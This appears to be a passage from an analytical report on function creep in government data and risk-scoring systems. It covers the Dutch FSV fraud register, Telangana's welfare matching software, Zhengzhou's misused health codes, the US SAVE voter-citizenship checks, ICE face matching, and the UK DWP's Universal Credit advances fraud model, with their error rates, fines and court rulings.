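PwC also searched about 300,000 emails from 18 shared mailboxes and found 536 cases in which staff had disclosed FSV information to outsiders. Its *Onderzoek Gegevensdeling met Derden* (2022) reports that four of these cases were emails containing lists, which covered 11,211 citizen numbers and went mostly to firms that were probably working for the tax authority. The other 532 cases concerned 851 people. About 90% of all disclosures went to public bodies, such as municipalities, benefit agencies and the police.

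In 235 cases the outside body had formally requested information, and tax staff added something from FSV, such as the fact that the person was in the register. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that staff also entered such requests in FSV, partly to keep track of them. This could create a loop in which a municipality's question about a welfare claimant's income becomes an entry. The next body that asks may then hear that the person is in the fraud register and take this as independent support for its own doubts.

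How often that happened is unclear. A later check by the tax authority found about 300 disclosures concerning 510 people. Staff may have added "booked in FSV" to the subject lines of some of the emails PwC counted only after sending them. All the recipients told the tax authority that they could find no consequences and would delete the data. This is fairly weak reassurance, because they were reporting on themselves and nobody can trace what officials said by phone. Still, most of the documented harm occurred inside the tax authority.

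### Exposure, fine and compensation

People usually had no way of knowing they were in the register. Letters asking them for evidence did not mention tips, partly to protect informants, and a formal request to see their own data would not have revealed an FSV entry.

An internal privacy check in April 2018 concluded that the purposes of the register were too vague. In May 2019 managers cut the number of users to about 1,300, but only by changing the internal link. A full assessment that November recommended phasing FSV out. The authority switched it off on February 27, 2020, weeks after journalists began asking about it. The broadcaster RTL and the newspaper *Trouw* published the assessment over the next two days.

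The data protection authority fined the Tax Administration €3.7 million in April 2022 for six violations, according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022). It charged €1 million for having no legal basis for the register, €750,000 for failing to specify its purpose in advance, as European data protection law requires, and another €750,000 for incorrect and outdated information. The rest was €500,000 for poor security, €450,000 for consulting the internal privacy officer too late, and €250,000 for keeping data too long. The minister did not dispute the facts, according to the decision by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

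The government then sorted everyone in the register by whether the register had harmed them. Of the 267,233 people covered by figures sent to the Tweede Kamer in 2023, 136,598 had experienced no effect, 113,298 had experienced effects that the government attributed to other causes, such as a justified tax correction, and 17,337 had been harmed by FSV. People whom officials had kept under intensive supervision too long were to receive €375, or €750 if the register also held sensitive data such as medical or criminal records. Many others would get only an apology and a letter saying "We do not see you as a fraudster."

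Compensation for refused debt relief took longer because it needed legislation. A bill, the *Wet onverplichte tegemoetkoming onterechte afwijzing buitengerechtelijke schuldregeling*, would pay people whom the tax authority had wrongly refused a debt settlement. The data protection authority has also continued its supervision, and in March 2026 it wrote to the state secretary about its reassessment of how the tax authority organizes privacy protection (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026)).

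### The childcare-benefit risk model

FSV was separate from the risk model behind part of the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, but the two are often confused. The NVVK, an association of debt-counseling organizations, wrote in its *Open brief aanpak FSV-gedupeerden met problematische schulden* (2024) that FSV had led to the scandal. The scandal also had other causes, including a rule that let the benefits office reclaim a whole year's childcare money over a small error.

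The model scored benefit claims for the risk that they were wrong, and officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand. Here too, they could not see why a claim had scored high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in late 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. A separate government scheme compensates affected parents, with at least €30,000 for each recognized victim.

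The government told parliament that the benefits office had used FSV data in 2013 to fill the model initially. If those entries were used as examples of fraud, the model would have learned partly from unverified suspicions, and a person who saw its score would have had no way to know that.

### From police profiles to ration cards in Telangana

Staff attached the suspicions in the Dutch register to the right people but lost the reasons for them. Samagra Vedika, a system in the southern Indian state of Telangana, sometimes attached facts to the wrong person. It collects records on individuals from many government databases and, according to Amnesty International (2024), relies on entity resolution, in which machine-learning software decides which records in different databases belong to the same person.

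The state police first used it to identify criminals, according to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center and carried out by The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists. The state government then began using it to decide who qualifies for welfare and to catch fraud. A loose match is useful to a detective, who can discard wrong leads, but a welfare office needs a much stricter match before it ends someone's food ration.

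The investigation describes a woman named Bee, whose late husband, Syed Ali, had pulled a rickshaw. The software confused him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car, and officials accepted the result. The welfare office saw that the household had a car, which disqualifies people, but the flag did not show that it was based on a partial name match. Officials had to supply reasons and evidence to disagree with the software, so it was easier to agree, even for someone who could have visited the family and looked for the car.

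From 2014 to 2019, Telangana canceled more than 1.86 million food security cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of this, because Amnesty International says the system has been in use since 2016. The government at first maintained that everyone removed had claimed fraudulently.

The state had approved the new use, but the people affected had no chance to contest it. The activist S. Q. Masood brought a public interest case, which the state's High Court dismissed because the pandemic lockdown had ended. On appeal, the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered field checks of all the canceled cards. Its order puts the number at 1.9 million, while the Deccan Herald reported 2.1 million cancellations based on 17 criteria.

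Al Jazeera's version of the investigation reported that by July 2022 officials had processed about 206,000 requests for re-verification and found about 15,500 applicants eligible, or 7.5%. That may support the government's claim that most cancellations were justified. But the figures leave out families who had moved, died or given up, and the department was checking its own decisions. Bee and at least four other women went to the High Court, which ruled in November 2023 that two of the petitioners were entitled to food. They then had to wait for the state to issue new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective. Posidex Technologies, the company that runs the system, did not respond to the journalists' questions.

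Two months after that ruling, the state invited applications for new ration cards and used the same technology to screen them, as The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported.

### Red codes for bank customers in Zhengzhou

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese cities used phone apps that gave each resident a colored health code. People with a green code could travel and enter public places, while a red code marked them as an infection risk and restricted their movement. In April 2022, several small banks in Henan province froze withdrawals, and customers traveled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Luo (2022) reported in *Fortune* that some customers' codes turned from green to red as they scanned in at the main railway station.

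The red codes had no medical basis. City investigators found that two officials had authorized them, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*. Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022) identifies one as Feng Xianbin, a senior official on the city's political and legal affairs commission. Three others carried out the change, and 1,317 depositors received red codes. Only 446 had scanned a code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou venue code that someone had sent them, so they posed no risk to the city even by the officials' false reasoning.

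The affair became public because customers complained online and to journalists. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, the city's discipline authorities investigated and, on June 22, announced that they had punished four officials and a manager at a data company.

Feng and his colleague deliberately repurposed the code. They knew that its stated meaning was false, and used it because other people would act on a red code without asking for the reason. No accuracy test would have prevented this, because the software did what its operators wanted. A record of who changed each code and on what medical grounds might have prevented it, since anyone checking the record would have seen immediately that the grounds were missing.

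The Dutch case required no bad intentions. One team ticked a box it thought harmless, another accepted the tick without question, and a third wrote the register into its instructions. Koops means this kind of gradual change when he calls function creep imperceptible. An agency looking only for abuse would miss it, because each employee could honestly explain their own step. Telangana lies between the two, since its government openly chose the new use but did not give cardholders a hearing before acting on the results.

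Sixth Tone reported that depositors in Zhengzhou were still getting red codes the month after the people responsible were punished.

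## A check built for one group is run on everyone

Telangana's software checked people who had applied for food. An agency can also run a check designed for applicants on a whole population, most of whom have asked for nothing and given no reason for doubt. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did this by opening SAVE, its system for confirming immigration status, to entire voter rolls.

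### From one applicant to a whole voter roll

Congress ordered the creation of SAVE in 1986 so that agencies could check the status of noncitizens who applied for certain public benefits. For nearly four decades it mainly searched DHS's own immigration records, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's 2026 order in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. Officials usually searched for one person at a time, using a DHS identifier such as an alien registration number.

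This suited the people it covered, because an immigrant who claims unemployment insurance has a DHS file and usually a card with the file's number on it. SAVE ordinarily had no records on people born in the United States.

Election officials could use the old system too, but they rarely did. They had to pay a fee for each search and provide an identifier that election offices seldom hold, according to *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the offices' agreements required a second, manual search when the first suggested that someone was a noncitizen or could not confirm their status.

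On March 25, 2025, President Trump ordered DHS to give state and local officials free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. The new SAVE opened eight weeks later, on May 22, with three main changes:

- It covers citizens by birth as well as immigrants.
- It draws on Social Security records, so an office can search with a Social Security number, or part of one, instead of a DHS identifier.
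- It accepts a file with thousands of names at once.

By October 2026, 101 election offices in 29 states had signed up to use the check on voters. It has processed at least 67 million registrations, according to PBS's *Critics fear a midterm purge*.

There is a good argument for the expansion. The Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025) presents accurate data as an alternative to making voters show documents. Requiring everyone to show a passport or birth certificate burdens every citizen, including those who don't have either one available. A good data check burdens only the few people whose citizenship it cannot confirm. The argument depends on how many of those people are citizens and what officials then do to them.

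### How a search runs, and whom it misses

The ruling in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes the process:

1. An election office enters each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number in a spreadsheet and uploads it.
2. DHS sends the data to the Social Security Administration (SSA), whose system looks for a matching record.
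3. SSA returns the result of the match, a citizenship code and other details, such as whether the person was born abroad.
4. If the code shows a citizen, the search ends and the office has nothing more to do.
5. If the code suggests a noncitizen and a DHS identifier is available, SAVE searches other federal records. Staff review the responses, and SAVE returns a status or asks for documents.
6. If no identifier is available, or the match is inconclusive, the search stops and SAVE asks the office to resubmit with more information.

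Since election offices seldom have the identifier, the sixth step usually means asking the voter for proof of citizenship.

Naturalized citizens are the most likely to have trouble at the third step. Suppose a woman gets a Social Security card as a permanent resident and becomes a citizen ten years later. She does not have to tell SSA until she requests a replacement card or claims a benefit, so her record can stay out of date for decades. The outdated record does little harm at SSA, because becoming a citizen would not necessarily affect her benefits. SSA cautioned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own programs, but "if used later for other purposes, it may not be current."

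Updating the record can also be difficult. One naturalized member of the League of Women Voters, a civic group that sued over the new system, tried and failed to do so before the November 2025 elections.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that runs SAVE, has identified two other common sources of error. Some people were born abroad as citizens but never obtained an official record of their citizenship. Others came as children with green cards and became citizens automatically through a parent, but nobody updated their files. The mistakes therefore mainly affect citizens with a family history of migration.

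### What officials found when they checked

County clerks were among the first to see the errors. A February 2026 investigation by ProPublica and the Texas Tribune opens with the clerk's list of flagged voters in Boone County, Missouri. A member of her staff had helped the second voter on the list register at his naturalization ceremony and had initialed his form. More than half of the people on the list turned out to be citizens. In St. Louis County, the list shrank from 691 names to 133. DHS sent corrections to five states.

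The reporters also surveyed county election offices in Texas and found that at least 5% of the people flagged there were citizens. That figure was a minimum, because it counted only people whose citizenship the counties had already confirmed.

In October 2025, Texas ran more than 18 million registered voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724, or 0.015%. In September 2026, the state announced that 578 of them, or 21%, had demonstrated their citizenship, as quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). For 506 of the 578, the proof was passport information that DHS added to SAVE after the state's search. Most of the known errors in Texas therefore occurred because SAVE did not yet include passport information that the federal government already held.

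Texas officials referred 117 cases of possible illegal voting to the state attorney general (Contreras, 2026, *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting*). The same day, state and federal officials announced separate charges against seven people in Tarrant County accused of voting as noncitizens. Noncitizen voting happens, and a state has good reason to look for it.

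If the 117 were all on the original list, about 2,030 flagged people are neither confirmed citizens nor suspected illegal voters. They probably include both noncitizens who registered, perhaps by mistake, but never voted, and citizens who had moved, missed the letter or could not find their papers. Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) cut its count for Texas from 2,724 to 117, which may be as misleading as the original number. The share of flags that were right could be anywhere from about 4%, if only the referred cases were noncitizens, to 79%, if everyone without proof of citizenship was.

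The share of wrong flags can depend heavily on who gets checked. In Maricopa County, Arizona, SAVE flagged 137 people on the voter roll, 60 of whom had voted. The county attorney investigated those 60 and found that 52 were citizens and eight were not, so 87% of the flags in this group were wrong. Noncitizens who end up on a roll by accident are less likely to vote than citizens are, so a list of flagged people who have voted should contain a larger share of citizens than the full list. The 87% figure therefore does not mean that SAVE is four times less reliable in Arizona than in Texas.

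The broadest evidence comes from an evaluation that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published on December 7, 2026. Friedman and his colleagues used detailed data from four jurisdictions. SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked, and at least 22% of those flagged were citizens, according to Stella, in *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*. The researchers think the real share is probably higher, because an office usually learns that a flag is wrong only when somebody finds proof, so citizens who never respond can stay counted as possible noncitizens.

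The 22% is a share of the people SAVE flagged, not of all voters, although some coverage blurred the two. Out of every 100,000 voters, SAVE flagged 18, and at least four of the 18 were citizens. According to *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026), the report concludes that SAVE performs poorly as the "sole arbiter" of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen. That conclusion is reasonable because SAVE can confirm the citizenship of most voters without anyone contacting them, which leaves a short list for officials to investigate.

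Utah used SAVE this way in April 2026, when it analyzed more than two million voter records and reported 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones. This result agrees with earlier audits, which the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) says found very few noncitizens among registered voters.

A flag also doesn't show whether someone is a voter. In July 2026, DHS claimed to have found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Most had applied to register but were still in "pending" status and had never been on the rolls, according to Groves (2026), in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*.

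### A very low error rate and 35 million people

By the time of the ProPublica and Texas Tribune investigation, seven states with about 35 million registered voters had reported their results. SAVE had flagged roughly 4,200 of those voters, or 0.012%.

Suppose the system wrongly flagged only 0.01% of citizens, which would be an excellent error rate for almost any laboratory test. Among 35 million citizens, that is 3,500 people, so five in six of the 4,200 flags would be wrong. If most flags are right, the real rate must be lower.

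| Citizens wrongly flagged | Wrong flags among 35 million voters | Share of the 4,200 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 3,500 | 83% |
| 1 in 38,000 | About 920 | 22% |
| 1 in 167,000 | 210 | 5% |

If the Bipartisan Policy Center's 22% applied to these seven states, SAVE would wrongly flag about one citizen in 38,000. That rate is very low, but a flag alone still wouldn't be enough to act on, because noncitizens on the rolls are about as rare. In Utah, noncitizens and likely noncitizens together made up about one record in 40,000. At these rates, about half the flags would be wrong, which is the same base-rate problem as in the benefits examples, at its most extreme.

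The average error rate also hides differences between groups of voters. If one voter in ten is naturalized and nearly all the errors affect those voters, their error rate is ten times higher, about one in 3,800. Testing SAVE on a random sample of 10,000 Texas voters would probably have turned up no errors. DHS could have tested it much more cheaply on people it had naturalized, since it knows they are citizens. The Washington Times (2026) reported that, according to critics, DHS did not test the new system before the rollout.

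USCIS reports an accuracy rate to Congress. It fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and the agency lowered its target from 99% to 97%. But the rate measures only how often staff reach the right answer when they review a record by hand. It cannot be used to estimate how many citizens the tens of millions of automated voter searches wrongly flagged, or to show that those searches are accurate.

Little of this evidence concerns noncitizens whom SAVE wrongly reports as citizens. The office stops checking once SAVE reports that someone is a citizen, so a noncitizen with a faulty record would go unnoticed. Like the housing office that never opens its unflagged files, states know how many flags were wrong but not how many people the check missed.

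### Whether states check before they act

DHS defends SAVE by arguing that it does not remove anybody from a voter roll. States decide who is eligible, and their agreements with USCIS direct them to contact a flagged person and obtain proof of citizenship. If every state investigated carefully, a wrongly flagged citizen would only get a letter and have to look for documents.

Experience with benefits gave DHS reason to doubt that all agencies would start the additional check when SAVE prompted them to. GAO's *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits*, an audit of SAVE by Congress's watchdog agency, had already reported how often agencies failed to do so.

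Missouri blocked flagged voters before anyone had checked them. Other states have either suspended registrations immediately or given voters about a month to provide proof. The federal government can also act on a flag directly. A USCIS spokesman told The New York Times that DHS had referred about 10,000 cases to investigators by January 2026.

Texas was more careful, but its citizens still lost registrations. The state told counties to treat SAVE's results as "weak matches" and investigate them, even though it considered the matches strong, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). Counties then sent letters giving people 30 days to prove their citizenship. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a U.S. citizen as a teenager, received one. If he did not reply by the deadline, the county would cancel his registration, though he could restore it later by showing documents, according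 to Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025).

The state could have cleared some people without writing to them. The Texas Department of Public Safety requires proof of citizenship or legal presence for a driver's license, but state officials did not check SAVE's list against the department's records before sending it to the counties, The Fulcrum reported. In July 2026, officials told counties to immediately reinstate any removed voters who had already shown the department proof of citizenship, according to *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* (Contreras, 2026).

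As in Robodebt, people had to clear up mismatches that officials could sometimes have resolved from government files, and failing to respond counted against them. A wrongly removed voter may not find out until election day, when it can be too late to find a naturalization certificate.

Even supporters of SAVE came to question its data. In late 2025 Jane Nelson, then the Texas secretary of state, called the system the most current and accurate source available to states. By April 2026 she was writing to federal officials to ensure that they were using the most accurate data (Contreras, 2026, *Texas election chief questioned federal citizen roll tool*).

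### League of Women Voters v. DHS

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued over the new system in September 2025. In November, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the federal district court in Washington refused to suspend it because they had not shown that it would cause irreparable harm. States then ran their rolls through it, and some League members lost their registrations after SAVE failed to recognize them as citizens. A court that needs proof of harm will often have to wait until a tool makes mistakes, which is a reason to require the evidence before a new use begins.

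The lawsuit also made public internal documents from July and September 2025 in which DHS described the change as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act, which requires federal agencies to announce new uses of personal records and invite comments. DHS also warned in these documents that gaps in SSA's citizenship data "could cause incomplete or false results". It issued its formal notice, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, in October 2025, five months after the launch. The notice invited comments, but the system it described took effect before anyone could submit them.

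On June 22, 2026, Judge Sooknanan set the expansion aside. She ruled that it violated the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers and related records. She also found it arbitrary and capricious, meaning the agencies had not adequately justified it. She did not need to decide a separate claim that the records were too inaccurate to satisfy the Privacy Act. Her ruling therefore mainly concerned the agencies' authority to build the system and whether they had followed the required steps, and it set no error rate that a future version would have to meet.

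The government appealed and asked to keep the system running in the meantime, but on September 4 the appeals court refused by two votes to one. The government argued that federal action had not injured the League's members, since state officials make the decisions. Judges Srinivasan and Wilkins replied that states run these checks because they expect the results to inform their decisions about eligibility, so the states' reaction is predictable. This reasoning also weakens DHS's defense that verification is up to the states, because an agency that supplies a flag for a stated purpose can foresee how others will use it.

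The two judges also noted that the government had raised its main arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing in the lower court. Judge Katsas disagreed and would have let the system run during the appeal.

On September 25, the Supreme Court's order in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) suspended Judge Sooknanan's ruling until the appeal ends, including any later Supreme Court review. Justices Jackson, Sotomayor and Kagan dissented. The order restores the system for now but is not a final decision that it is lawful.

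The Supreme Court's order had little chance to affect the November elections. Federal law bars most states from purging their rolls within 90 days of an election (Associated Press, *Supreme Court lets Trump use revamped voter eligibility database*, 2026), so states could use SAVE mainly to check individual voters. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, expected no profound effect on how elections run and thought the order might even be a small win for the voter rolls. Bulk searches are the greater risk, and the 90-day limit on them lapses after each election.

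In its second December report, the Bipartisan Policy Center says that election offices cannot treat SAVE as a reliable long-term source without explicit authority from Congress. It recommends adapting Help America Vote Verification, a system that SSA created in 2004 to check people who register to vote with a Social Security number. Checking citizenship would also be a new use for that system, but Congress would have to debate and approve it. A new law would do more to settle whether the check is authorized than whether it is accurate. If the adapted system relied on the same SSA citizenship codes, it would miss the same naturalized citizens unless the agencies also updated the records.

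### Faces matched on the street

Immigration agents are using another federal identity check far outside its original setting. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face and search government databases for a match. The technology news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 and reported that it used a system built to identify people entering and leaving the country.

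At an airport gate, that system can compare a traveler with photographs of the few hundred people booked on the flight. On a street, the officer may have no idea who the person is, and 404 Media reported that the app could search about 200 million images. If the software mistakes one stranger for another once in a million comparisons, a search of 300 photographs would produce a wrong match about three times in 10,000, while a single search of 200 million would produce about 200 wrong matches for the software to choose among. Modern face recognition can be much more accurate than that, but street photographs are often poorly lit or taken at an angle, which makes errors more common.

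An agent testified in an Oregon case that two scans of the same woman had produced two different names, 404 Media reported in January 2026. At least one of the names must have been wrong. One case is not enough to calculate an error rate, but it shows why an officer needs other evidence.

Officers may not always look for evidence of citizenship. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match in the app as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and had said an officer could disregard a birth certificate if the app identified its holder as a noncitizen. By contrast, Texas gives a voter whom SAVE wrongly flags at least 30 days to produce a birth certificate.

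DHS classified the app as "high-impact" in its inventory of AI systems, published in January 2026. The inventory showed that ICE had been using the app since May 2025 and had not finished assessing its effects.

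## Why agencies extend their tools, and when reuse has worked

Agencies that extend a tool before they finish assessing it, as ICE did, usually have ordinary reasons. British officials have explained theirs in some detail because Parliament and the national auditor regularly question them about benefit fraud.

### Easy data and promised savings

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. In 2025–26 it overpaid £6.7 billion, or 8.5%, of this benefit through fraud and error. The auditor qualified the department's accounts for the 38th year running, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

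Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, gave MPs two reasons for trying new fraud checks on Universal Credit first: it loses the most money, and its modern computer system makes the data easy to reach (Public Accounts Committee, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). Convenience also drew the US Bureau of Prisons to PATTERN, since every prisoner already had a score when the pandemic began.

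Promised savings add to the pressure. The government has awarded DWP £6.7 billion over nine years for work on fraud and error, and official forecasts of benefit spending already include the expected savings, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Stopping a check therefore leaves a shortfall in the public finances. Robodebt's designers also promised savings before anyone had tested the method at scale.

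In an answer to Parliament in October 2026, DWP said it had committed to £14.6 billion in gross savings by the end of 2030–31 (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Some MPs wanted faster progress, but the department rejected their call for a "more stretching ambition" (Dunton, *DWP rejects call for 'more ambitious' fraud and error reduction target*, 2026).

Agencies also expand programs that succeed. In Targeted Case Review, staff ask people already on Universal Credit to prove that their details are correct. DWP uses simple rules to choose most of the cases. The program began in February 2022 with seven staff and had about 6,000 by March 2025. Over the same period, the savings DWP expected from it rose from £2 billion to £13.6 billion. In late 2025 the Treasury paid to extend it to Pension Credit, a benefit for older people on low incomes. Schofield called this a "virtuous circle",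 in which a small trial that shows a return attracts money for a larger version.

As the program grew, the share of reviewed claims found to be wrong fell from 32% of 25,000 reviews in 2022–23 to 20% of 924,000 in 2024–25. DWP mainly judges the program by total savings, which kept rising. Anyone who looked only at the latest proposal to expand it would have seen a good record.

Moving to Pension Credit changes both the problems to detect and the meaning of payroll data. Undeclared income from self-employment is a leading cause of Universal Credit overpayments, whereas the main problems in Pension Credit are time spent abroad and undeclared savings. Officials designed Universal Credit around the monthly pay records that employers send to the tax authority, so the legal definition of earnings matches the data and software can adjust payments automatically. Schofield told MPs that this match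 does not hold for Pension Credit, so a person has to interpret the same records. Robodebt's designers ignored this kind of mismatch when they treated annual pay as proof of fortnightly income.

### What contracts leave open

Purchasing may also encourage agencies to extend their tools, though the evidence is less direct. In its manual, Northpointe invited agencies to configure COMPAS for "various decision points", so the product did not limit Wisconsin to the use it started with. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), which analyzes 51 freedom of information requests to DWP, lists eight companies that have helped develop the department's fraud software. One of them, Kainos, built a "Common Risk Engine" for £3.3 million. DWP redacted so much of the document describing this engine that outsiders cannot tell how it relates to the department's other models.

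Another DWP document describes shared data services meant to raise productivity and improve customers' experience as well as reduce fraud. Almost any later use would fit a purpose that broad. If a contract were written the same way, an agency would have no reason to go back to its supplier, or to its own lawyers, when it found another use for the software.

### The case for reuse

Agencies have good reasons to extend a tool. Building a separate one is slow. DWP began developing three new fraud models in 2022–23 and had put none of them into use by October 2025. Neil Couling, who leads its work on fraud, told MPs that undeclared partners account for about £1 billion in overpayments. If an existing tool could prevent even 1% of that, it would save about £10 million, more than twice what DWP's only live model saved in three years.

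Agencies should also compare a new use with what officials do now, which may be worse. DWP once interviewed everyone before paying a Universal Credit advance, a loan that covers the wait for the first regular payment. After it opened online applications, it received an estimated 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Bringing back interviews for everyone would stop some fraud, but DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, so interviews would also delay help for a very large number of honest people.

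Some tools transfer. OxRec still ranked people well when researchers moved it from Sweden to England, and mostly needed a new baseline. An agency can also build a new model on data it has already prepared. DWP told the auditors that Denmark has about 100 machine-learning models for tackling fraud, and that this was possible only because the Danish government had spent three to four years making its records accurate and compatible.

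### A model for one kind of request

In May 2022, DWP put a machine-learning model into use to check requests for advances. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record, gives its task as classifying these requests as high risk of fraud or not. The process is as follows:

1. Someone asks for an advance, and the system sends data from their claim to the model.
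2. The model, which learned from the outcomes of past requests, estimates the probability of fraud.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, payment pauses and the request goes to a caseworker.
4. Caseworkers also receive some randomly chosen low-risk requests. They do not see the scores and do not know whether the model sent a case.
5. The caseworker reviews the evidence, then pays or declines. A person who is declined can apply again, and the refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim.
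6. The outcome goes back into the model's training data.

The fourth step keeps caseworkers from assuming that every case they see is suspicious, and it provides a comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection.

DWP arrived at that figure by comparing the share of high-risk requests that caseworkers confirm as fraudulent with the share in a sample that combines high- and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If the sample were half high-risk and half low-risk, its fraud rate would be the average of the two groups' rates, so the high-risk rate could be at most twice the sample's. DWP presumably means that it drew the same fraction of each group, so that the sample resembles all requests.

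A model that is 2.9 times better than chance can still be wrong in most of the cases it flags. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, only about 6% of the requests it flagged would be. DWP published the ratio without the underlying rates, and it refused a freedom of information request for the model's error rate.

A low rate of correct flags can be acceptable if a flag does little harm. People whom the model flagged and a caseworker then approved had a median delay of one day. That is a mild harm for most people, but the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and people who ask for an advance may have nothing to live on while they wait.

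The auditors report estimated savings of only £4.4 million over the three years to March 2025. Schofield wrote in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 requests the model flagged, so the savings come to roughly £630 per rejected request. DWP cannot separate the model's cost from its other spending on data analysis, so nobody can say whether the model has paid for itself.

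The department also credits the model with helping to cut advances fraud by more than half. Schofield's letter gives estimates of £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap, and he acknowledged that DWP does not run random checks to measure the fraud directly. Other controls, such as identity checks, began in the same years.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that such limited gains raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. A DWP spokesperson replied that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "real people always make the final call". The auditors were more favorable than Selman and encouraged DWP to keep testing new approaches. Both views are reasonable, because the random comparison is better evidence than most agencies have for their tools, but DWP needs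 to know the cost before it can call the model good value.

### Who gets stopped

DWP compared groups on how often the model flagged their requests and how often caseworkers refused the flagged ones. On either measure, a value of 1 means the same rate as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
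| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over had far more extreme results, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and those flags were right much less often. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for these older groups. Flags on foreign nationals were right about as often as flags on UK nationals, so checking only whether flags were equally reliable would reveal no problem. But honest foreign nationals were more than twice as likely as honest UK nationals to have a payment held up. Both can be true if caseworkers refuse a larger share of one group's requests.

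In August 2026, IMA (2026), the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reported that DWP had convinced it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That rules out direct use of nationality as an explanation, but other inputs may be associated with nationality, and the people affected face the same delay either way.

DWP's test for a good result is too lenient because it covers only whether the two measures move in the same direction, not by how much. The result for couples passes because the model flagged them less often and was right less often when it did. But a flag on a couple was right only about a quarter as often as a flag on a single person, a wider gap than the one for people aged 55 to 65. A flag also counts as right whenever a caseworker refused the request, even if the person was honest but could not produce the documents.

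DWP could test for differences by age, but not by the other eight characteristics protected by UK equality law: race, sex, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. The department analyzes a characteristic only when it has answers for at least 70% of people, and too few of those the model flagged had answered its optional questions. This rule guards against misleading results, but it also means DWP can examine less when people disclose less. In evidence to MPs, Amnesty International said the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

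Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier analysis, from February 2024, had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Selman called the department's approach "hurt first, fix later". DWP replied, then and in 2025, that a person always makes the decision and that it had no serious concerns about unfair treatment. It kept the model running and promised to retrain it. An assessment of the model's effectiveness, dated July 2026, accompanies the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

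### Separate models for other risks

DWP piloted separate but similar models for undeclared partners, income from self-employment, capital (savings and other assets) and housing, as UKAuthority reported, rather than extending the advances model to these kinds of fraud. The advances model would have been a poor substitute because it was trained to recognize false requests for a one-time loan at the start of a claim, while an undeclared partner may move in years later. Couling told MPs that no data can prove that two people live as a couple, so even a well-made model for this risk can only flag people to ask.

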